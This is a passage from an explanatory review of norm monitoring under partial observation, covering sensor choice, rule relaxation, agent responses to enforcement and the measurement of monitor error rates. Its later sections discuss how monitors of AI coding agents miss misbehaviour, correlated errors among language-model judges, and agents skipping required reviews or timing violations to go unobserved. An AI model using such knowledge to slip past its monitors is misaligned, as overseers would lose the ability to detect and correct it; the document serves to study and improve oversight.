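The researchers' main test simulates an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor receives noisy readings of the vehicles' positions for 15 steps and must estimate the risk of a collision in the next 25. In another version, they withheld some of the system's variables from the learning program. They compared their monitor with two that learn directly from data without a model of the system. One used regression, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error margins to predictions. Each monitor faced 500 test cases, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

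Each error rate in the table is an average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals the area under that rate's curve.

| Monitor | False negatives, all variables | False positives, all variables | False negatives, some withheld | False positives, some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Model with ranges | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.675 | 0.197 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.754 | 0.172 |
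| Conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.591 |

The false negative figures are high even for the ideal monitor because the average includes thresholds close to 1, at which it raises almost no alarms. An operator would choose one threshold and should look at the error rates there. The averages are still useful for comparison. The false positive figure is the average risk a monitor assigns to complying runs, and 1 minus the false negative figure is the average risk it assigns to violating runs. With all variables, the ideal monitor averages 27.5% false negatives and 16.4% false positives, so even perfect knowledge of the probabilities separates the two groups only modestly.

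With all variables available, the model with ranges performs close to the ideal monitor, with slightly fewer misses and slightly more false alarms. With some variables withheld, it has even fewer misses and even more false alarms. The missing information may not be the only cause, because the researchers also stopped the learning earlier in that version, when the ranges of estimated risk were up to ten times as wide.

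Regression misses more violations than the ideal monitor in both versions. Conformal prediction misses far fewer but raises about three times as many false alarms. Adding the two error rates would hide this difference, since with all variables the sum is 0.886 for conformal prediction and 0.889 for the ideal monitor. Skurka and colleagues say conformal prediction has poor accuracy because it was designed for systems that don't behave randomly.

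Averages over thresholds can hide other errors too. In a test with two robots that must avoid each other, an ordinary hidden Markov model with single values instead of ranges scored 0.761 for false negatives and 0.171 for false positives, almost the same as the ideal monitor's 0.761 and 0.170. But it underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, usually slightly, and its overestimates in the others balanced this out. The model with ranges scored 0.706 and 0.214 and almost never underestimated the risk. In a further test with situations that were rare in training, the ordinary model rated some high-risk cases as low-risk.

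A model with probability ranges isn't guaranteed to be cautious when it lacks relevant variables. In a version of snakes and ladders with some variables withheld, such a model underestimated some risks and, at some thresholds, missed more violations than the ideal monitor. The proof doesn't cover these cases, because no choice of probabilities can make an incomplete set of states match the real system.

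Skurka and colleagues also tried focusing the simulations on situations where the monitor's range of possible risks was still wide. In a larger version of the robot test with some variables withheld, this reduced the average gap between the monitor's risk estimates and the ideal monitor's from 0.075 to 0.047. The false positive figure fell from 0.153 to 0.122, but the false negative figure rose from 0.700 to 0.765, because narrower ranges make a monitor less likely to overestimate the risk. The change made little difference in the aircraft test. On the two largest aircraft models, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, possibly because violations were much rarer there and the learning stopped too soon.

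## Is it better to let the monitor see more or to give it an easier rule?

A designer whose monitor leaves too many runs undecided can let the monitor see more, or replace the rule with one that the monitor can already check. Only letting it see more can settle whether a run kept the original rule, because the easier rule is a different one. Neither remedy is always available. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, point out that a designer can't rewrite a law or a contract to suit the sensors, and that more sensors may cost too much. They and others have therefore looked for ways to make better use of the sensors a monitor already has.

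### Combining monitors

Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by intersecting their candidate sets, keeping only the runs that appear in every set. If each monitor is correct, the actual run is in every set and therefore in their intersection, so the combined monitor is correct too.

Their example has four possible runs, which differ only in whether each of two statements is true at the second step. Suppose the statements are "the left lamp is on" and "the right lamp is on", and the rule is that exactly one lamp must be on. One monitor sees only the left lamp, and the other only the right.

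| Lamps on | Keeps the rule? | Candidates, left lamp seen | Candidates, right lamp seen | Candidates, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | {both, left} | {both, right} | {both} |
| Left | Yes | {both, left} | {left, neither} | {left} |
| Right | Yes | {right, neither} | {both, right} | {right} |
| Neither | No | {right, neither} | {left, neither} | {neither} |

Each monitor always has one complying and one violating candidate run, so it returns indifference on every run and would look useless if tested alone. Together, the two monitors identify the actual run and decide every case.

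The two answers have to stay separate. A single monitor that checks whether both lamps are on outputs "no" in three of the four runs. Two of those runs keep the rule and one breaks it, so a "no" doesn't show whether the rule was kept.

Each of these monitors checks one formula of linear temporal logic, which divides the runs into those that satisfy the formula and those that don't. Bulling and colleagues prove that, when some runs comply with the rule and others violate it, such a monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent to the rule or its negation. A single monitor therefore has to test the rule itself, however complicated it is. Together, *n* formulas can divide the runs into as many as 2ⁿ groups, one for each pattern of yes-or-no answers, so a few simple tests can check a complicated rule.

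Often some of the patterns can't occur. In the example of two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, Bulling and colleagues combine three tests. Each concerns what the right-hand car does whenever the left-hand car drives onto the stretch:

- A: the right-hand car keeps waiting;
- B: the right-hand car stays on the stretch;
- C: the right-hand car drives onto the stretch at the same time.

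| What the left-hand car does | A | B | C | Keeps the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drives on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drives on while the other car waits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drives on while the other car is on the stretch and stays there | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drives on together with the other car | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drives on as the other car leaves, or later | No | No | No | Yes |

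If the left-hand car never drives on, it trivially meets all three conditions. Only five of the eight patterns occur, and none of them is mixed, so the tests together decide every case, though no single test does. A "yes" to test A, for example, could mean that the left-hand car ignored the other's priority or that it never moved.

Bulling and colleagues prove that deciding whether a combination is sufficient is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the system, the formulas and the rule, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Their procedure picks a pattern of answers and checks whether both a complying run and a violating run fit it. If both do, the combination is insufficient. There may be 2ⁿ patterns, but the procedure holds only one in memory at a time.

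Bulling and colleagues also ask whether some subset of the available monitors would be sufficient, which is equally hard. Adding a correct monitor can only shrink the candidate sets, so if any subset is sufficient, the full set is too. Choosing a subset therefore matters only if monitors have costs, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Adding tests to one monitor

The monitors of Alechina and colleagues apply a set of yes-or-no tests at each step. An extra test can split a cell but never merge two, so it can't make a decided run undecided. If the ring-road camera gains a test for whether a car is going 60 mph, its mixed cell {60, 70} splits and the camera can decide every case. A test for 80 mph would add no information, because the camera can already infer the answer.

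Alechina and colleagues state this result as an equivalence, saying that one set of tests includes another exactly when it leaves no additional runs undecided. The converse is false, because a set can leave no additional runs undecided without including the other. Suppose that one camera can test a car's position and whether its speed is 60, while another can test its position and whether its speed is 70 or 80. Both cameras are perfect for the 60 mph limit, so neither leaves a run undecided that the other decides, yet neither set of tests includes the other. A designer may therefore be able to use a cheaper and quite different sensor for the same job.

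The test worth adding depends on the rule. In Ferrando and Malvone's inspection run, the rover's monitor left all six rules undecided. A test that distinguishes cuts from stains would let it match a monitor with full sight on the three rules about cuts, and a test for gamma radiation would let it do so on the other three.

Ferrando and Malvone automate this choice with monitors that have limited resources for separating look-alikes and score each group of look-alikes by how much it matters. Their four scoring methods did about equally well in the test with random rules, perhaps because the groups matter about equally under such rules.

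### Working out what the monitor missed

A monitor can sometimes infer an unseen action from what happened before and after it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* illustrates this with three robots that move between six offices, labelled a to f. Every robot must move at every step, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupied at the start of the step. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

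Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. At the first step, the cameras record only robot 1, which moves from a to b. At the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 must have broken the rule by entering office a at the first step, when robot 1 still counted as the office's occupant.

No camera shows where robot 2 went, but the only corridors from d lead to a and e. Both offices were occupied, so robot 2 broke the rule either way. The paper calls a violation *identified* if the monitor can determine which action broke the rule, as with robot 3, and *discovered* if it can determine only that some action did. A monitor that checked only the recorded moves would have reported neither violation.

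The paper compares two methods of reconstruction. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the record and accepts the actions that appear in all of them, which takes exponential time. Approximate reconstruction considers each robot separately, without checking which actions could happen together, and takes polynomial time. It also reports a violation if everything a robot could have done breaks the rule.

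Full reconstruction lacks this last check. In the example, it finds two combinations, one with robot 2 in office a and one with robot 2 in office e. Neither move appears in both combinations, so it accepts neither move and misses the violation, even though each combination contains one.

The researchers ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each, in which robots moved at random through randomly generated buildings. With two to five robots and three to ten offices, the monitors detected these shares of the violations:

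| Corridors with cameras | Recorded moves only | Full reconstruction | Approximate, identified | Approximate, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% | 68% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 88% | 3% |
| 80% | 76% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

A monitor using either reconstruction method detected more violations with cameras in 40% of the corridors than a monitor without reconstruction did with cameras in 60%.

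Full reconstruction detects more violations than approximate reconstruction when the agents' actions depend on one another. The researchers also generated random actions and rules, in which some actions were possible only alongside others. With up to five agents and a 40% chance that the monitor saw each action, full reconstruction detected 56% of violations, approximate reconstruction 45%, and a monitor without reconstruction 32%.

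Like other monitors that rely on a model of the system, this one can raise false alarms if the model is wrong. It needs the correct initial state, each action must always have the same effect, and only the agents' actions may change the situation. If robots could stand still, the monitor couldn't conclude that robot 2 had broken the rule. The simulations satisfied all these assumptions, so they show how much reconstruction can help but not how many false alarms it would raise in a real building.

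### Choosing whom to watch

Some monitors can follow only a few agents at a time. In Criado and Such's method, the monitor predicts what each agent could do next and then watches the agents whose actions are most likely to be relevant to a rule.

In one example, three users share files, and nobody may open a file that another user has open. User 1 hasn't logged in and can only start a session, so the monitor assumes that action. User 2 already has a file open and can upload, download or close it, all of which the rule allows. User 3 can log out, open the file that user 2 is using, or open another file. If the monitor can watch only one user, it should watch user 3, because only user 3's next action could break the rule.

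The monitor ranks agents by the product of two fractions. One is the share of an agent's possible actions that might break a prohibition or fulfil an obligation, and the other is the share that certainly would, given the information the monitor has. Both fractions are 0 for user 2 and 1/3 for user 3. User 3's score is therefore 1/9, although the paper gives 0.17.

Criado and Such compared this method with choosing agents at random in two sets of simulations. One used random actions and rules, and the other used more than 2,900 real American laws on the confidentiality of patients with communicable diseases. In the second set, each simulated doctor decided at random whether to check the law before releasing data. The table gives the share of violations detected with the faster, approximate version of the prediction.

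| Share of agents watched | Random rules, random choice | Random rules, prediction | Patient laws, random choice | Patient laws, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

When the rules were random and the monitor observed one agent in five, prediction doubled the number of violations detected. Random choice did worse with random rules than with the patient laws, probably because the monitor had to see the action and also know whether a rule applied at that moment, which was unclear when it had missed other agents' actions.

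### Choosing which sensors to buy

A designer often has to choose the sensors before the system starts. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives the example of a smart home with a budget of 5, where an air conditioner sensor costs 5 and a window sensor costs 1. Two rules forbid users to raise or lower the temperature setting, and a third forbids them to open the window while the air conditioner is on.

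The window sensor is cheap, but a monitor with only this sensor never reports a violation, because it can detect that somebody opened the window but not whether the air conditioner was on. The air-conditioner sensor is enough to check both temperature rules.

Criado scores a set of sensors by how much of each rule the set covers. The window rule has three parts: the forbidden action, the condition that activates the rule, and the condition that ends it.

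| Sensors | Raising the temperature | Lowering the temperature | Opening the window | Total score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Air conditioner | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Finding the set with the highest score within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But the score has diminishing returns, so a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The program can therefore approximate the best set quickly by building two sets and keeping the better one. It builds the first by repeatedly adding the sensor that raises the score most, and the second by repeatedly adding the sensor that raises it most per unit of cost. The score of the set it keeps is guaranteed to be at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score, and is usually much closer to it.

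The guarantee applies to the score, not to the number of violations detected. The window sensor, for example, scores 1/3 but detects nothing. Detection can even have increasing returns, as with the two lamps, where neither monitor is useful without the other. A program that adds sensors one at a time may miss such a pair.

In 1,000 runs of a randomly generated simulation, Criado's method detected on average 7% to 16% more violations and fulfilments than a monitor that bought the cheapest sensors until its budget ran out. In small scenarios, it detected 89% as many as the best possible set of sensors, which Criado found afterwards by trying every set. A monitor that chose its sensors again at every step detected 1% to 4% more than Criado's method, but Criado's method took 71% to 94% less time.

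On four standard planning problems, in which the agent pursued a goal instead of acting at random, Criado's method beat the step-by-step monitor by 17% to 114% and the cheapest-first monitor by 7% to 12%. But the rules and sensors were still random, so the results could be quite different in a real building with a few crucial rules.

*Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) describes a program that first lists, for each rule, every set of monitors that can detect its violations. The program selects only complete sets, so it doesn't spend the budget on useless partial ones. Each rule is weighted by the harm that a violation does, and the aim is to cover as much harm as possible within the budget.

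They compare two shortcuts. One takes the rule with the greatest harm and buys the cheapest set that covers it, then moves to the next rule. The other counts only monitors that it hasn't already bought and takes the rule with the most harm per unit of extra cost. Suppose that the budget is 10 and there are three rules:

| Rule | Harm | Monitors needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | x | 6 |
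| B | 9 | y | 5 |
| C | 8 | y and z | 5 + 3 |

The shortcut that considers only harm selects x for rule A and has too little budget left for any other rule, so it covers a harm of 10. The shortcut that considers the extra budget each rule needs selects y for rule B, after which rule C needs only 3 more. It covers a harm of 17 and uses 8 of the budget.

In tests on eight planning domains, both shortcuts covered more harm than a simple method that ranked monitors by how many rules each could partly detect. That method also ignored cost and harm, so partial detection may not be the only reason it did worse. The shortcut that counts extra cost was usually the more accurate and handled almost 300 rules in under a second, whereas an exhaustive search became impractical with a few dozen. The tests assumed the monitors could always see the result of an action, which makes the problem easier than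 it would be in practice.

### Replacing the rule with an easier one

Alechina and colleagues keep the monitor as it is and change the rule. The monitor must be able to check the new rule fully, and every run that breaks the new rule must also break the original. Among the rules that meet both conditions, they look for the one that misses the fewest violations of the original.

One example is a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A computer can't easily judge whether the feedback is good, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment. A lecturer who fails this check has certainly not given proper feedback, but one who passes it may still have written nonsense.

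A designer can also choose which part of the rule to relax. A few accurate cameras on a motorway in effect ban speeding only near a camera. For the same money, more cameras with lower accuracy would enforce a limit over more of the road, but the limit would have to be higher.

The construction starts from the patterns of test results that the monitor can receive. For any condition in the rule, such as "the car is at position 2 at 60 mph", Alechina and colleagues define two replacements that use only these patterns:

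- the *inner approximation* consists of the patterns for which the condition is always true;
- the *outer approximation* consists of the patterns for which the condition may be true.

The ring-road camera distinguishes two patterns at position 2, "70 or less" and "over 70". The condition may be true or false under the first and is false under the second. The inner approximation is therefore empty, and the outer approximation is "at position 2 at 70 or less". The paper calls the patterns θ₁ and θ₂ and prints θ₂, the pattern for 80 mph, as the outer approximation, but by its own definition it should be θ₁. With θ₂, the new rule would require drivers to go at 80 mph.

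Each part of the rule gets the approximation that makes the rule harder to break.

| Part of the rule | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that activates it | Inner | Inner |
| What it requires or forbids | Outer | Inner |
| Deadline | Inner | Outer |

With an inner activating condition, the new rule applies only when the monitor's observations guarantee that the original rule applies. An outer requirement accepts anything that might satisfy the original requirement. An obligation is broken if it is still unmet at its deadline, so the new deadline arrives only when the original deadline has certainly arrived. A prohibition ends at its deadline, so the new prohibition ends as soon as the original may have ended.

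If a run breaks the new obligation, it also breaks the original. The original must have been active, nothing can have satisfied it since, and its deadline must have arrived, perhaps at an earlier step.

On the ring road, the obligation to drive at 60 becomes an obligation to drive at 70 or less, and the ban on driving at 70 or 80 becomes a ban on driving at 80. Both amount to the same enforceable rule, "not over 70". The camera can check this rule for every car and nobody is punished unfairly, but drivers at 70 break the original rule without being punished.

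Alechina and colleagues prove that their construction is optimal. Any other rule of the same form that uses the monitor's tests and never flags a complying run misses at least as many violations. They require this to hold in every system that fits the designer's background assumptions, because a rule tailored to one system could depend on a coincidence. For example, if every car that entered the ring road on the day of the test happened to be red, "a red car appears" might serve as the activating condition, but it would not work for a blue car.

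Finding the optimal rule for *k* tests can mean examining up to 2ᵏ patterns, or about a billion for 30 tests. Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is at least as hard as computing an interpolant. If one formula implies another, an interpolant is a formula that the first implies, that implies the second, and that uses only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long, so no method could write them down quickly. But the designer does this work only once. When the system runs, checking the new rule takes a fixed amount of memory and time proportional to the length of the run.

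The easier rule doesn't help the monitor catch any new violations. The monitor can check it fully, so any run that breaks it lies in a cell where every run breaks it. All of those runs also break the original rule, so a monitor with the original rule would already have reported a violation. That monitor might even report more, because the easier rule applies to each step's pattern separately and can't use later evidence. If a car at 70 always set off a visible warning sign further along the road, a monitor with the original rule could catch it, but a monitor with the rule "not over 70" would still miss it.

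The benefit is that drivers learn which rule is actually in force, and the designer can judge whether enforcing it would bring behaviour close enough to what the original rule was meant to produce.

### Choosing a stricter rule instead

Swapping the inner and outer approximations everywhere produces a stricter rule. Any run that violates the original rule also violates this one, so a monitor that checks it misses no violations but raises false alarms. The stricter rule is useless with the ring-road camera. No reading proves that a car was driving at 60, so the rule would forbid cars to pass position 2 at all.

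Now suppose that the camera is slightly better and that some cars drive at 50. The camera can identify 50 and 80 but can't tell 60 from 70. The limit is still 60.

| Speed | Cars per 1,000 | Breaks the limit? | Breaks "not over 70"? | Breaks "not over 50"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | 300 | No | No | No |
| 60 mph | 600 | No | No | Yes |
| 70 mph | 80 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80 mph | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

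The easier rule misses 80 violations, while the stricter one raises 600 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. An easier rule suits a system that punishes agents automatically, which is the case Alechina and colleagues have in mind. A stricter rule suits a system in which a missed violation is dangerous and an alarm leads only to a check or a short pause. The case for a stricter rule is also stronger if agents can easily comply with it. Drivers who know about it can avoid an alarm by slowing down to 50, though their journey will take longer.

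An operator can also use both rules. A car that breaks the easier rule has certainly broken the limit, and one that keeps the stricter rule has certainly stayed within it. The operator can then investigate the cars in between, here those at 60 and 70, which are the same cars the monitor would have left undecided under the original rule.

### How agents respond to being watched

Agents may change their behaviour when they learn what the monitor enforces, which the examples so far have ignored. A driver who learns that the camera enforces only "not over 70" may speed up from 60 to 70. If half of the 900 drivers at 60 in the original ring-road example did this, missed violations per 1,000 cars would rise from 80 to 530, and the camera would still report 20.

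Krzisch and colleagues assume that penalties are high enough to stop agents from breaking any rule whose violations the monitors can detect. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) considers agents that weigh the penalty against the chance of being caught, which it calls the rule's *enforcement intensity*. The agents may misjudge this chance.

Their example is an agent that crosses a grid of 25 cells, one of which is a no-parking zone. Parking there brings a reward of 0.5 if nobody notices and a penalty of 1 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *q*, the average gain from parking is

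0.5(1 − *q*) − *q* = 0.5 − 1.5*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below one third.

Eleven agents each learned to behave under a different enforcement intensity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers then put them all in a world where the intensity was 0.5. Agents that had learned to expect less enforcement received more penalties than they expected and earned less. Agents that had learned to expect more enforcement earned what they expected, so they had no sign that they were wrong.

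Meneguzzi and colleagues say that the overcautious agents could have earned more by parking, but with the rewards they give, parking loses 0.25 on average at an intensity of 0.5. The claim would be true at an intensity of 0.2, where parking gains 0.2. At that intensity, an agent that believed the intensity was 0.6 would wrongly avoid parking and, as long as it never parked, would never discover its mistake.

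Penalties correct an agent that underestimates enforcement, but they don't correct one that overestimates it. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an authority could exploit this by enforcing a rule strictly when agents first arrive and relaxing once their habits have formed. The monitor would then detect a smaller share of violations, but there might be fewer violations to detect. The scheme is fragile because agents can discover that enforcement has weakened by occasionally testing the rule or hearing from others who have.

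It also conflicts with one of the reasons for adopting an easier rule. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which rules are really in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply, but the authority described by Meneguzzi and colleagues saves money only as long as the agents don't know this.

The same difficulty affects the choice of whom to watch. In Criado and Such's simulations, agents acted at random and couldn't respond to the monitor. But a user who knew how the ranking worked could wait until another user had a higher score and then open the forbidden file unobserved. Making the monitor's choice partly random could counter this, but would use some of its limited capacity on agents that are unlikely to break a rule.

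## How can error rates be measured when nobody has seen the whole run?

Calculating an error rate requires knowing which runs broke the rule. In the ring-road examples, the number of cars driving at each speed was given. In practice, people or programs label each run as compliant or in violation. If they too see only part of the run, they may mislabel some runs, which can make the monitor look better than it is.

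### Labels with the monitor's blind spots

Suppose the traffic office tests its camera by asking staff to label 1,000 cars from the camera's own readings. As before, 900 cars drive at 60 mph, 80 at 70 and 20 at 80. The staff label the 20 cars with a reading of "over 70" as violations and all the others as compliant. If the office passes every undecided car, the camera catches only 20 of the 100 violations, but the test scores it as catching every violation and raising no false alarms. The test counts the 80 cars at 70 as correct clearances because the staff couldn't tell from the readings that they were speeding.

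The labels and the monitor usually share only some of their errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains an invented example in which 20% of the people tested are ill. Researchers judge a new test, which actually detects 80% of ill people, against an older test that detects only 50% of them but never gives a healthy person a positive result. The counts below apply the example's percentages to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill.

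| | The tests err independently | The tests tend to miss the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the old test, and also by the new one | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Missed by the old test, but found by the new one | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Missed by both, counted as correct clearances | 20 | 36 |
| Measured share of ill people detected | 80% | 96% |
| True share | 80% | 80% |

Ill people whom only the new test finds count as false positives. The test's measured false positive rate is therefore 18% in the first column and 16% in the second, although the true rate is 10%. Similarly, a monitor that sees more of a run than the people who label it can be marked wrong when it is right.

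Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulates the extreme case of a classifier no better than a coin toss. The labels are wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier makes the same mistake in each of those cases. With 500 violating and 500 complying runs, the classifier classifies 250 of each correctly. But 150 of its 250 errors in each group match a wrong label and count as correct, so it appears to be right 80% of the time.

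Using a different program to label the runs doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of AI system that grade texts such as essays and chatbot replies. "Decision models" only return a probability for each permitted answer, while language models can reason before they answer. In the cases where a decision model was most confident and disagreed with the human label, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, the answers would have matched about half the time. More expensive language models also repeated these errors. Some of the overlap may come from the human labels, which are noisy.

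*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A better model may therefore give better labels overall but still miss what the monitor misses.

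Statistical methods can correct for imperfect labels, but they usually assume that the labels and the monitor err independently. When *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several such methods on data with shared errors, all of them performed poorly.

### Tests with a known answer

A tester can record some runs in full and let the monitor see only part of the record. The robot simulations in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* worked this way. The simulator tracked every robot's moves, so the researchers could count violations even in corridors without cameras.

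The measured rates then apply to the recorded runs, which may differ from ordinary ones. A simulator produces only the behaviour its designer included, and full logging may be too slow or intrusive for a system in daily use. A log meant to be complete can also omit something that matters to the rule. If the ring road's log contained each car's position but not its speed, it would not help test the camera.

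Planting violations often takes less work. The office could send 50 of its own drivers past the camera at known speeds and count how many it catches. The result depends on which violations the office plants. The camera would catch all 50 drivers if they drove at 80 mph and none if they drove at 70, so a high score on planted violations is weak evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

The count of real cases also has to exclude planted ones. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour, so the total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

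The third remedy is to compare the monitor's alarms with an independent record, such as accident reports or complaints. The record doesn't have to be complete. In the first column of the typhoid table, the old test misses half of the ill people. The measured share is still correct because the new test does equally well on those the old test found and those it missed. The comparison fails if conspicuous violations are more likely both to enter the record and to trigger the monitor.

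According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. How strong this evidence is depends on how many reports there were and on whether employees notice the same obvious misbehaviour that the monitor flags. In a comment under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a team member says the team checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. The extra checks help to the extent that those monitors miss different things.

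### Reviewing only the flagged runs

Even when reviewers can establish the truth, an operator may ask them to investigate only the runs that the monitor flagged. They then learn how many alarms were false but not how many violations the monitor missed. Doctors face the same problem when they offer biopsies mainly to patients with abnormal scans. Calculating a test's accuracy from the checked cases alone causes an error called *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

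Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Ill, among those with a biopsy | Estimated number ill in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 who were ill, or 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. The researchers Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that applies the share of ill patients found in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. This gives 100 × 50/75, or about 67, ill patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40, or 50, with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan detected about 67 of 117 ill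 patients, or 57%. The correction also lowers the false positive rate from 42% to 9%.

The method assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because of their symptoms, those patients were probably ill more often than the other 360, which would make the estimate of 50 too high. Reviewers of a monitor make the same mistake if they pick unflagged runs that look suspicious and treat them as typical. Choosing the unflagged runs at random avoids this. When several monitors influence which runs get reviewed, a version of the correction in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* treats each combination of results as a separate group.

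Precision is less vulnerable because it concerns only the flagged runs. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision stays unbiased if the test result alone decides which patients get checked, but not if other information about the patient also influences that decision.

Error estimates can also be biased if flagged and unflagged cases get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung scan study in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of disease, which could leave some missed cases uncounted.

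For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 sessions with AI coding agents. Transluce particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases, so it had a second model argue against cases that the first had flagged as severe. This could remove false alarms but could not find violations that the first model had missed. Transluce also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set of sessions. It found that omissions, such as an agent's failure to start a required review, were harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because a judge has to check the entire transcript to establish that something never happened.

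### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs and flags 100. Reviewers with full records confirm that 60 of the flagged runs are violations. They find none in a random sample of 300 of the 9,900 unflagged runs. Under the Begg and Greenes correction, the monitor then appears to have caught 100% of violations.

If a random sample of 300 unflagged runs contains no violations, the true share of violations among unflagged runs could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This is because, if the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use the *rule of three* as a shortcut for this upper limit, which is about 3/*n* when a random sample of *n* cases contains no violations.

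One per cent of 9,900 is 99, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from 60 of 159 violations (about 38%) to 60 of 60 (100%). A larger clean sample would narrow the range.

| Unflagged runs reviewed, all compliant | Violations that may remain | Lowest plausible share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 86% |

The rule gives a slightly pessimistic figure in the last row, where the reviewers have examined almost a third of the runs. The other rates are much less uncertain. Precision is 60%, and the false positive rate is about 0.4% whether the monitor missed no violations or 99.

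If the sample of 300 had contained one violation, we would have estimated that the monitor missed 33 violations and caught 65%. If it had contained two, the estimated share caught would have been 48%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical data. In their example, finding one ill patient instead of two among the 40 normal scans raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive check. The measure of accuracy was about as imprecise as in a study of 100 people who all had the check.

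Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily from unflagged runs that came close to the alarm threshold, then scaling up the violation count from each group separately. They still need to sample the runs that looked harmless, because a violation that left no trace in the monitor's observations will be among them. All these calculations require reviewers who can recognise the violations that the monitor missed. If they work from the same incomplete record as the monitor, they can't conclude anything about events missing from that record, even if they find no violations in a sample of 300 runs.

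### Scoring undecided verdicts

Even when every label is correct, a monitor's score depends on how the tester treats undecided runs. The ring-road camera makes no errors when it reaches a verdict, but it reaches one for only 2% of all cars and catches 20% of the violators. All four rows below describe the same 1,000 readings.

| Treatment of undecided cars | Accuracy | Share of violators caught | False positive rate |
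|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100% | 100% | No complying cars left to count |
| Count them as cleared | 92% | 20% | 0% |
| Count them as flagged | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Count each one as an error | 2% | 20% | 100% |

The score of 92% sounds good until one compares it with a camera that is switched off, which would score 90% by clearing everybody.

A tester can avoid choosing among these conventions by reporting the number of runs in each of the verdict table's six cells, along with the share of runs decided. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

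| | Violation | Compliance | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Violated | 20 | 0 | 80 |

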